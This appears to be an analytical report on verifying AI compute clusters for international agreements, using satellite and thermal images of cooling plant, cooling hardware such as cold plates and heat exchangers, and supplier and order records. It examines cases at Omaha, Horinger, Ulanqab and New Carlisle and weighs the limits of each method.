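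Many air-cooled GPU halls still need substantial outdoor equipment. If the owner uses chilled water to cool the room's air, the building has chillers or cooling towers for its full heat load, like the 100 MW cloud hall described earlier. An observer who relied on cold plate orders would miss such a cluster, but satellite images would still show that the building gives off a lot of heat. New Carlisle's first 16 buildings are harder to detect because they have neither cold plates nor the outdoor units.

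### Liquid-cooled racks in air-cooled halls

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have designed liquid-to-air units so they can install liquid-cooled racks in halls built for air cooling. The chips have cold plates, but the liquid never leaves the row of racks.

Microsoft introduced its version, the "sidekick", with its own Maia 100 accelerator. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling* explains that the company hadn't designed its existing data centers for large liquid chillers. The sidekick stands beside the rack and works like a car radiator. According to DatacenterDynamics, the sidekick has no plumbing connections outside the rack. That suits the many buildings that cool with outside air and have no chilled water for a CDU.

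Microsoft now calls the device a heat exchanger unit (HXU). A diagram from Microsoft (2025) shows pumps, fans, hoses, and sensors for pressure, flow and temperature around the heat exchanger, so it does most of what a CDU does. In *Next Generation HXU*, a post by Microsoft employee andy_reg (2025), the company announced a version that removes more than 240 kW per rack, twice as much as the first generation in the same floor space. Rahkonen gives 40 to 70 kW as the usual range for this type of cooling.

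The new unit has enough capacity for any of the Nvidia racks discussed so far, including Vera Rubin at 227 kW. So a Rubin GPU needs a cold plate, but its owner doesn't necessarily need a building water loop. Microsoft already does this with the previous generation, connecting GB300 racks to heat exchanger units in its air-cooled data centers. It says the units let it add AI capacity quickly in existing buildings.

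Meta's Catalina system takes a similar approach. Its 72 Blackwell GPUs sit in two racks, and cabinets beside the racks release the heat into the room.

Amazon built its In-Row Heat Exchanger for racks such as the GB200 NVL72. According to TechRadar, AWS vice president Dave Brown said existing liquid cooling systems would take up too much floor space, require major building work or use much more water. The Amazon unit pumps coolant through the cold plates and then through fan-blown coils in the same row. *Amazon Web Services unveils custom cooling for Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports that this lets the company install dense racks without major renovation. AWS expects the units to use 9% less water than its evaporative air-cooled data centers because they capture heat at the rack before it spreads.

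These units take heat out of a dense rack, but the hall still has to get rid of it. A 240 kW rack needs about 13 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. A hall that can remove 10 MW of heat can hold about 74 GB300 racks at 135 kW each, or some 5,300 GPUs, however well the units work. An owner would need to convert many halls or one exceptionally large building to assemble a frontier cluster this way.

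| Arrangement | Cold plates | Water loop to the racks | Outdoor cooling units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 in a standard AWS building | No | No | None obvious |
| Air-cooled GPUs in a chilled-water hall | No | No | Chillers or cooling towers |
| Liquid-cooled racks with liquid-to-air units | Yes | No | Whatever the hall already had |

Purchase records could reveal the cold plates in the last arrangement, but satellite images might not, because a Microsoft hall cooled by outside air could hold GB300 racks and still have no chillers.

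### Huawei's Ascend systems

Nvidia can't legally sell its most capable accelerators in China, so large Chinese clusters increasingly use Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's best-known system for them, the CloudMatrix 384, spreads the heat over far more racks than Nvidia does. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks of 32, with another four racks of network switches. The system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

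If the Nvidia rack draws 120 to 132 kW, those figures put the Huawei system at about 490 to 540 kW, an average of 31 to 34 kW for each of its 16 racks. Even if the switches drew no power, the racks with accelerators would draw only 41 to 45 kW each. Purpose-built halls can cool racks this dense with air, but owners can also use liquid, so rack density alone doesn't show which one a site uses.

Huawei could spread the chips out because it connected them with optical fiber instead of the short copper cables in Nvidia's racks. The system's 6,912 optical transceivers increase its cost and power use. Patel and colleagues argue that this design makes sense in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce.

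In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 64 of its newer Ascend 950 chips in each computing cabinet, twice as many as a CloudMatrix rack. The design includes liquid-cooling connectors that engage as each unit slides in, much like those in Nvidia's racks. Huawei is therefore also moving towards liquid cooling for its largest systems, though about a generation behind Nvidia.

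### What stands at Ulanqab

One of the larger Chinese sites with visible cooling equipment is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, probably from Ascend 910C chips. Its owner, the data center company VNET, says it designed the campus for large language models and handles requests related to training. Epoch AI thinks the user may be ByteDance, but calls this speculative.

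Satellite images show chillers at the Ulanqab campus. Builders had installed some by February 2025, before they had finished any of the roofs, and by May 2026 the ninth building had all of its chillers but still lacked part of its roof. The chillers could be cooling either the air in the halls or water for cold plates. An observer could therefore find the site from its outdoor plant without learning whether any liquid reaches the chips. The same is true of Huawei's campus at Horinger, where analysts inferred AI from cooling towers.

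Ulanqab could also get a much larger cluster. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans a site of about a gigawatt there that could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

### Do export controls make the test weaker in China?

Chips available to Chinese companies seem easier to cool with air than the newest American ones. The CloudMatrix 384 has about a third of the rack density of a GB200 NVL72. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier export rules, is limited to 400 watts, and server makers sell it in air-cooled boxes of eight. A Chinese company could build a large cluster from either without cold plates, which an American company would need if it wanted to use Rubin.

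Many large Chinese clusters probably have cold plates. China's efficiency rules encourage owners to install liquid cooling even when air would work, and the country's builders appear to be adopting it quickly. Still, a lack of cold plates isn't strong evidence that a Chinese site is not a training cluster.

Less efficient chips also make a site easier to find by its total heat. Patel and colleagues calculate that the CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same computing. Epoch AI's estimates for Ulanqab and Abilene imply a ratio of about 2.2. A site using the chips assumed at Ulanqab would need over 1,800 MW of IT power to match Abilene's capacity, compared with Abilene's 824 MW. Export controls may therefore make it less useful to search for liquid cooling in China and more useful to search for large heat-rejection plant. That second search would lose its advantage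 if the owner cooled with outside air, as Amazon does in Indiana. Inner Mongolia's cold climate would make that fairly easy for much of the year.

### Which new accelerators can air still cool?

In *Flexible Cooling for AI Growth*, Microsoft engineers (Bianchini, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) call air cooling impractical for accelerators above about 1 kW per chip. This is a useful rule of thumb, though the B200 already reaches 1 kW and server makers still sell it with air cooling.

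Most of the leading designs for 2026 and after need liquid cooling. Nvidia's Rubin has no air-cooled version. AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators, also relies on liquid. Google has used liquid for its own AI chips for years. According to Patel and colleagues, after Nvidia announced its 72-GPU rack, many chip designers changed their plans to resemble it, so density is rising even among companies that don't use Nvidia's chips.

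Trainium3 is the main exception. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to launch Trainium3's successor, Trainium4, in 2027. Patel and colleagues expect Trainium4 to have twice as many memory stacks as Trainium3 and four times the memory bandwidth, which will probably raise its power use. Amazon would have some room to stay with air cooling. If it kept 32 chips in a rack and could cool 56 kW, as Nvidia's densest air-cooled layout requires, each chip could account for about 1.75 kW, 50% more than the estimate for Trainium3. But the chip might get too hot for a reasonably sized heat sink before the rack reached that limit. Epoch AI expects the standard AWS building to become less viable as density rises.

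Air-cooled clusters will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity even if their owners keep them running. Total capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and all the new capacity were liquid-cooled, the air-cooled share would fall to a third of its present level in one year and a ninth in two. The share will fall more slowly than that because companies are still installing Trainium3 and older Nvidia designs.

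Bianchini and colleagues, like Uptime Institute, expect most general-purpose servers to stay air-cooled. Microsoft is designing AI data centers for 2028 and later with separate water loops for air-cooled and liquid-cooled equipment. Cold plates should therefore become a more reliable sign of accelerators as operators retire the older chips. But New Carlisle could remain a large exception for some time. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 1,925 MW of IT power in early 2028 and that the 14 buildings still to come will use Trainium3. Most of the Trainium3 racks that Amazon ordered for 2026 were air-cooled.

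## What can be read from cooling plant seen from above?

Satellite images show only the outdoor part of the cooling plant, which analysts use to estimate how much heat each building can release. They have to infer the type of chip from that estimate. If a building can release far more heat than ordinary servers would produce in the same floor area, its racks are probably dense, and dense racks probably hold accelerators.

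Using visible cooling plant to identify AI clusters can lead to two kinds of error. Amazon's New Carlisle campus could be missed because it has accelerators but no obvious cooling plant, and the Vega Bitcoin mine could be mistaken for an AI site because of its cooling plant.

Analysts use images for three tasks: finding data centers, estimating their size, and working out what their owners use them for. Cooling plant helps most with estimating size.

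### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Generators can look like chillers, since both are long boxes in neat rows, but FAS notes that generators have no visible fans. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

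Identifying cooling equipment from above requires very sharp images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that can date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof, but each pixel covers 10 meters, so a large cooling tower fills about one pixel. For cooling equipment, Epoch AI prefers commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which show the number of fans on each unit.

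The analysts first decide what type of equipment they are looking at. They then count the units and note the number of fans on each, the diameter of the fans and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch AI has specifications for hundreds of cooling products, and it used them to fit a regression, a formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from these visible features. It has one formula for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. The next step is

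$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the plant also removes from power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE. A site with 50 chillers of 2 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.1 would have an IT power of about 91 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 would give 127 MW for the whole site.

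### Google's towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's formula converts these numbers to a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document lists a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The listed capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the image.

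That convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 15°F, the same flow would carry 1.5 times as much heat. The close match therefore shows that the formula can estimate a tower's nominal size from a photograph, but not how much heat the building actually releases.

The difference is large at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW, but dividing 210.5 MW by any plausible cooling overhead would give at least 175 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter chips in the future. Cooling capacity is therefore closer to an upper limit on a building's IT power than to a measurement of it.

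It takes another step to get from power to computing capacity, and images are no help with it. Unless a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then divides the IT power by the power of each chip plus a share of the other equipment. The result depends heavily on the date:

| Building at Omaha | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
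|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of building 1 on the same power. An analyst who knew the heat output of both buildings but not the age of their chips could not tell which had more capacity.

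### How wrong the estimates can be

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double what Epoch AI's formula predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The errors found so far are smaller. In the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact. In other cases they compared their estimates with another reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were 77 to 118% of that value.

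However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these same reference values, so it will probably do worse at new sites. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that the model's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means roughly 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside that range.

Analysts can narrow the range by using other evidence. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, including the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports. These gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, FAS puts the range of Epoch AI's estimates at about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. FAS got a closer estimate from the substations. The local utility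 had given the capacity of one as 150 MW, and FAS inferred another 150 MW from a second substation of about the same size. The utility's later announcements roughly confirmed this.

Epoch AI made a much larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The formula gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

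A cooling tower removes far more heat for its size than an air-cooled chiller, so confusing the two matters. Each tower fan in Omaha accounts for about 15 MW. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each. Even if they are among the largest models, at about 2 MW, each fan accounts for only about 80 kW.

The analysts noticed the Fairwater mistake because the result was absurd. If the same mistake had turned 60 MW into a believable 120 MW, they might have missed it. Epoch AI now sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment more reliably. That is practical in Wisconsin, but a state that wanted to hide a cluster would not allow the flights.

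### Three zones at Horinger

Analysts used cooling plant at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to judge what buildings were for, as well as how big they were. The campus suits this unusually well because its west, south and north zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings in the same climate, and builders began clearing land for all three at the same time. Differences in cooling are therefore likely to reflect differences in what is inside.

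Cottier and Bye compared two buildings in the north zone with two in the south in an image from August 18, 2026. One northern building had three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers on its roof, and the other had no visible cooling equipment. Both southern buildings had many more towers and chillers. Because AI racks give off much more heat than ordinary ones, Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

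That left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the south zone and two in the west. The cooling model gave them a combined IT capacity of 286 MW.

Epoch AI then multiplied the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, because owners don't always fill their racks and the share in use can't be seen in images. This reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW. Of that, 170 MW is in the three of the four buildings that were operating by August 2026. One of them has about 83 MW and the other two have 42 to 45 MW each, so even Huawei's AI buildings can look much the same and differ by a factor of two in cooling.

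The analysts also looked for signs that the plant was running. In one image, water vapor seems to be rising from the towers of a building in the west zone. In others, some of the tower fans have colored "ghosts" beside them, because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and a turning blade moves in between. Cars parked outside one southern building were a further sign.

To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed them four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so the computing capacity is much less certain than the power.

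### What confirms the Horinger reading?

The best support comes from Huawei's own documents about the campus's AI servers, which make it likely that Huawei does AI work at Horinger. As Cottier and Bye present them, the documents cover the campus as a whole, so they don't show which zone the work is in.

Building 6, in the south zone, is still under construction, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. It will reportedly have room for 100,000 accelerator cards and use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. That fits the idea that the south zone is for AI, although the report is about a future building rather than those now running.

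Chip sales offer a weaker check. The estimate implies that the campus had used 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. This check could have shown that the estimate required an impossible number of chips, but it can't confirm that the buildings contain accelerators, because the estimate already assumes they do.

The case against AI in the north zone is weaker than the case for AI in the other zones. Huawei may not have finished installing the cooling there. In February 2025, building 4 in the south zone was complete except for several cooling towers, which were in place by March 2026. The equipment in the north zone had not changed for at least six months by August 2026, but Huawei could still add more. Huawei could also cool accelerators there with outside air in Horinger's climate, as Amazon does in Indiana. That seems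 less likely, because Huawei chose cooling towers for the buildings next door.

So Epoch AI is probably right about all three zones, though this is more certain for the two with heavy cooling. A list of equipment by building, or a photograph from inside the halls, would confirm or refute it.

The analysts also had information that a state with an undeclared cluster wouldn't provide. They knew that Huawei owned the campus, and they had the company's description of the servers. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI likewise had the owner's statement that the campus was for large language models.

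### How small a site can observers find?

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

This sample is too small to establish a cutoff at 10 MW. It apparently had only four sites below that size and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The program could also have missed all four by chance, since a program that misses half of all small sites would miss four out of four one time in 16.

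The perfect score on large sites is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites there were. If there were ten, a program that missed a quarter of large data centers would still have about a 6% chance of finding all ten. With 100, a perfect score would be much stronger evidence. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. They acknowledge that their figure for detectable sites rests on this single analysis.

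For their physical argument, which doesn't depend on Clymer's program, they compared the cooling that clusters of different sizes would need with what ordinary US commercial buildings already have.

| Cluster size | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers | Towers at 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
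| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers at 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units at 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of buildings that small have cooling towers, but small buildings far outnumber large ones, so that is still a lot of buildings. Many of them have small rooftop towers, though, whereas a 10 MW site would have tall towers on the ground.

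The argument's weak point is that the owner can choose other equipment. Five air-cooled chillers of 2 MW each could remove the same heat without towers. That would still be a lot of cooling for a small building, but the chillers would look more like the equipment at a hospital.

The limit also depends on heat rather than computing, so a site just under 10 MW can hold more computing capacity each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 10 MW would support about 41,000 H100-equivalents in three years, up from 10,000 today. Frontier clusters are growing quickly too, so this matters most for a treaty that sets a fixed limit on computing.

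Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest disguise. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff can come and go unnoticed, and little unusual construction is visible. If the building were a working factory, its own cooling towers could also help explain the heat.

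### What thermal images add

An ordinary satellite photograph shows that a cooling unit exists, but often not whether it is running. Horinger was an exception because the fans were visibly moving. Thermal cameras can show which equipment is in use because they detect infrared radiation from warm surfaces.

SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center building at Vineland whose reported start date was October 2025. Cooling units were installed across the whole roof, but all of them were cold in the thermal images, so the building was not yet operating. An analyst who had only counted the units could have concluded that 50 MW was in operation.

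Satellites can now do something similar, though less sharply. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 thermal satellite on March 30, 2026. According to FAS, the satellite's resolution of up to 3.5 meters is unusually fine for a thermal camera, and it would probably show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that such images can show when a site starts up and whether all or only part of it is running. SatVu has an interest in this claim because it sells the images, but the claim is modest and fits the drone survey's findings.

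At 3.5 meters per pixel, one of the Omaha cooling towers would be only about three pixels long and two wide. Analysts could not count its fans, so they would still need ordinary images to identify the equipment. Cooling towers may also stand out less than dry coolers that release the same amount of heat, because much of a tower's heat leaves as water vapor rather than hot air.

Thermal images might help most with buildings like Amazon's, whose halls have no obvious cooling units to count but still have to release hot air. It is uncertain whether a satellite could measure that heat well enough to estimate a building's power.

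Heat does not reveal what the computers are doing. SatVu (2025) promoted its technology with a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, showing the active cooling systems and substations. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* dates the image to 2023, before SatVu's first satellite failed. The site belongs to a Bitcoin mining company, but an AI cluster drawing the same power through the same type of plant would have looked the same.

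*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. The owner has to release that heat somewhere, so the idea is sound for a building that ought to be cool, such as a warehouse. It is much less promising for a cluster inside a chemical plant or paper mill, which gives off heat day and night anyway. For data centers under the sea, Teague and colleagues expect thermal detection to work only in very shallow or calm water.

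### Why experts disagree about satellite images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing used for AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary, the number of chips, their type and the power consumption are hard to determine from an image.

FAS accepts that satellite images can't show GPUs, but argues that they are valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Its example is a planned 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

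The evidence since then favors FAS on power. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, close enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 500 MW one. Heim and Pilz were right about the chips, because Epoch AI identifies the chip type from sales and ownership data rather than from images. They also have a point about consumption, since a count of cooling units shows the most heat a site can release, not how much it releases on a given day.

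Outdoor cooling equipment is probably a poor guide to whether a data center is used for AI, since the same chillers and towers can serve AI data centers and others. Scher and Thiergart accept that cooling equipment might distinguish the two, but expect a state to hide the difference fairly easily. Sharing the same outdoor equipment would make hiding it easier. The specialized parts are indoors, which weakens Wasil and colleagues' suggestion that satellites could identify "specialized cooling units".

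The difference can still be useful when an owner isn't hiding anything. Horinger suggests that analysts can sometimes tell AI buildings from conventional ones if they can compare similar buildings with the same owner. FAS notes that images of an unfinished hall may also show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks. Dividing the cooling capacity by the number of racks would give a rough rack density, which is the figure that best separates accelerators from ordinary servers. However, analysts would need an image taken before the roof went on, and a Bitcoin mine with dense racks would still look like an AI site.

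Backup generators might help to distinguish AI sites from Bitcoin mines, which need fewer of them because they can tolerate interruptions. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load, so this difference is shrinking.

The sources disagree most sharply about whether satellites can find sites in the first place. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 MW. FAS calls satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can be too generic. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, despite Clymer's program.

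These views are easier to reconcile if we separate recognizing a data center in an image from searching a country for one. According to FAS, commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometers, so one set of images would cost at least $18 million, and an analyst would need new ones to follow construction. A government could afford this, but a research group would have to search smaller areas. Free Sentinel-2 images could narrow the search to large areas of recently cleared land.

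A complete search would also leave many sites to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. That estimate is probably too low because it misses many data centers in China and many that companies run for themselves. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

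Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a source other than overhead images. It found Amazon's Mississippi site after reading that the company had data centers in Madison County and then looking there for freshly cleared land. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. Both searches covered small areas where someone had already reported a data center, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft was trying to hide its sites.

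## What do orders and supplier records reveal?

Epoch AI found Amazon's Mississippi site only because it already knew which county to search. Cooling suppliers could provide better leads, since they usually know where they delivered their equipment. They also know about the cold plates and coolant distribution units indoors, which satellite images can't show. But each supplier has only part of this information, and little of it becomes public.

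### One purchase, many sellers

Suppose a cloud company wants to fill the 100 MW accelerator hall described earlier, with 662 GB300 racks and 56 CDUs. It rents the building from a colocation landlord, which leases data center space to other companies. The cloud company knows the chip, the rack and the address, but each of its suppliers knows less.

Some cloud companies buy their racks directly from contract manufacturers, and others buy from brands such as Dell, which gained market share for a second quarter in a row, according to the research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Either kind of server maker assembles the racks, so it knows the accelerator model and the rack density. It also has a delivery address, though this may be a warehouse.

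The server maker buys cold plates from a specialist that has to know the chip, often well before it launches. Baird's *CoolIT Is Acquired by Ecolab*, a summary from an investment bank that advised on the sale, says CoolIT develops its cooling technology with leading chipmakers and cloud companies. But the cold plates go to a server factory, which may be on a different continent from the data center, so the specialist may know less about the site than other suppliers do.

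CDUs often reach the hall by another route. The landlord may install them as part of the building, or the tenant may bring its own, and a mechanical contractor connects them to the pipes. The CDU supplier needs the flow, pressure and temperatures to quote a price. It may also send technicians to start up the units, which lets them see the hall. The supplier doesn't need to know which chip the racks contain, but an engineer could often guess from the flow each rack needs.

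Some suppliers sell to both data centers and server makers. CoolIT designs products for both, according to ESG Today's *KKR Impact Fund Earns 15x Investment*. It could receive a cold plate order from a server factory and a CDU order from a data center landlord without knowing that both are for the same hall.

The table gives a rough judgment of what each company would know, based on what its part of the work requires. Contracts vary, and a secretive buyer could use code names or intermediaries.

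| Company | Final site | Rack density | Accelerator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server maker | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Cold plate maker | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Landlord | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Mechanical contractor | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| CDU supplier | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Chiller maker | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

An AI developer that rents the finished computing from the cloud company might not appear in any of these suppliers' records.

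Cooling records could still help outsiders find the buildings that house AI chips. Public sources trace most frontier AI chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI's own estimate of its coverage is higher, but it still leaves more than half of AI computing without a known location. Chip sales records are good for identifying owners and CDU and chiller records are better for identifying buildings, so a government that could match the two would learn more than it could from either alone.

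### What investors get to see

Companies leave almost all of this detail out of their public reports. Vertiv, for example, sells power equipment as well as cooling. Vertiv (2026) announced sales of $4,313 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 61% in a year. Organic orders, which exclude the effects of acquisitions and exchange rates, more than doubled.

Vertiv's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave neither its total backlog of unfilled orders nor its book-to-bill ratio (new orders divided by sales), as 张 pointed out in *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%*. A year earlier, Vertiv had published both, with a backlog of $9.5 billion and a ratio of about 1.4. Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026) reported in February that the backlog had reached $15 billion and that the company was moving away from quarterly order reporting because the figures were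 so volatile.

An outsider can estimate the figures Vertiv left out. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 must have been about $2.7 billion, so a ratio of orders to sales of 1.4 implies orders of about $3.75 billion. If orders more than doubled over the next year, they came to at least $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or over 1.7 times that quarter's sales.

That calculation is informative about demand but doesn't show where the equipment is going. Vertiv divides its sales into three regions, each at least as large as a continent. Sales in the Americas grew by 74.5%, which is consistent with a building boom there, but the figure is too broad to locate individual sites.

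The totals also don't show how much liquid cooling Vertiv sells. Late in 2025, the worldwide market for direct liquid cooling was on track for just over $2 billion a year. Even if Vertiv had made all of those sales, they would equal only about a seventh of the $14.65 billion it expects to sell in 2026. The liquid cooling market has grown since, but most of Vertiv's revenue must still come from other products.

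Acquisitions can also hide a supplier's sales. The water treatment company Ecolab completed its purchase of CoolIT in July 2026 for about $4.75 billion and said CoolIT's sales had more than doubled so far that year (Ecolab, 2026). CoolIT is now part of a larger Ecolab business that serves chip factories as well as data centers. If Ecolab reports only the combined sales, outsiders will no longer be able to track CoolIT's.

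News reports and public tenders sometimes name a buyer, as with Google's talks with Envicool and China Telecom's purchase of modular data centers. These sources are much more useful than revenue totals, but a company or government that wants to hide a site can usually keep its name out of them.

Payment records could give investigators an earlier warning, because some buyers' payments appear in bank records before their equipment arrives. Vertiv's deferred revenue, which is mostly money that customers have paid for work it hasn't yet done, rose by about $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as one way to verify an AI agreement. They warn that an organization could forge its documents, though this would be harder if its staff could safely report the forgery.

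### A growing and crowded market

Large industrial companies have been buying liquid cooling businesses. Schneider Electric of France took control of Motivair in early 2025. Eaton, an American maker of power equipment, agreed that November to buy Boyd's cooling business. Daikin, a Japanese air-conditioning company, bought Chilldyne. Other suppliers include Delta Electronics of Taiwan, which also makes power supplies for servers, and Chinese companies such as Envicool.

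The market research firm Dell'Oro Group publishes the most widely quoted figures on this market. The ones below come from Data Center Frontier's *From Silicon to Cooling*, tED Magazine, Business Journal Daily and Converge Digest. "Physical infrastructure" means power and cooling equipment, racks and related products.

| Period | What Dell'Oro measured | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | All physical infrastructure | 18% |
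| Third quarter of 2025 | Direct liquid cooling | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | All physical infrastructure | 20% |
| A quarter of 2026 | All physical infrastructure | 28% |
| A quarter of 2026 | All cooling equipment | nearly 50% |

The 28% needs some care, because Dell'Oro had widened its coverage of heat-rejection equipment, which added about $1 billion to the market it measured.

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, account for much of the growth. According to Converge Digest, spending by the top ten grew more than 30% in the third quarter of 2025. In 2026, service providers reached a record share of manufacturers' revenue, but Dell'Oro also counts smaller AI cloud companies, colocation landlords and data center developers in that group. IEEE ComSoc describes a more detailed report for Dell'Oro's customers that separates hyperscalers from other clouds, landlords, telecom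 companies and enterprises. Even an exact share for hyperscalers would differ from the share for frontier clusters, because hyperscalers also build cloud halls and inference sites.

Specialists underestimated this growth. In July 2022, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling to Exceed $1 Billion in Market Revenues* predicted that cold plate and immersion systems together would pass $1 billion by 2026. By late 2025, direct liquid cooling alone was on course for twice that. When demand is this hard to predict, suspicious purchases are hard to spot, because anyone looking for them would first have to know what normal demand looks like.

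### Are there few enough suppliers to watch?

Monitoring suppliers works best when a buyer has few to choose from. Teague and colleagues consider it one of the best ways to find an undersea data center, because few factories can make the large pressure vessels and few ships can lay the power cables.

AI chips have the same advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the fast memory that accelerators use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories necessary for AI chip production. They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. A suspicious cooling order can only lead inspectors to a building, where they would still have to look for chips.

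Cooling has no comparable bottleneck. Other industries also use all the main parts of a CDU. CoolIT started out making liquid cooling for desktop gaming computers.

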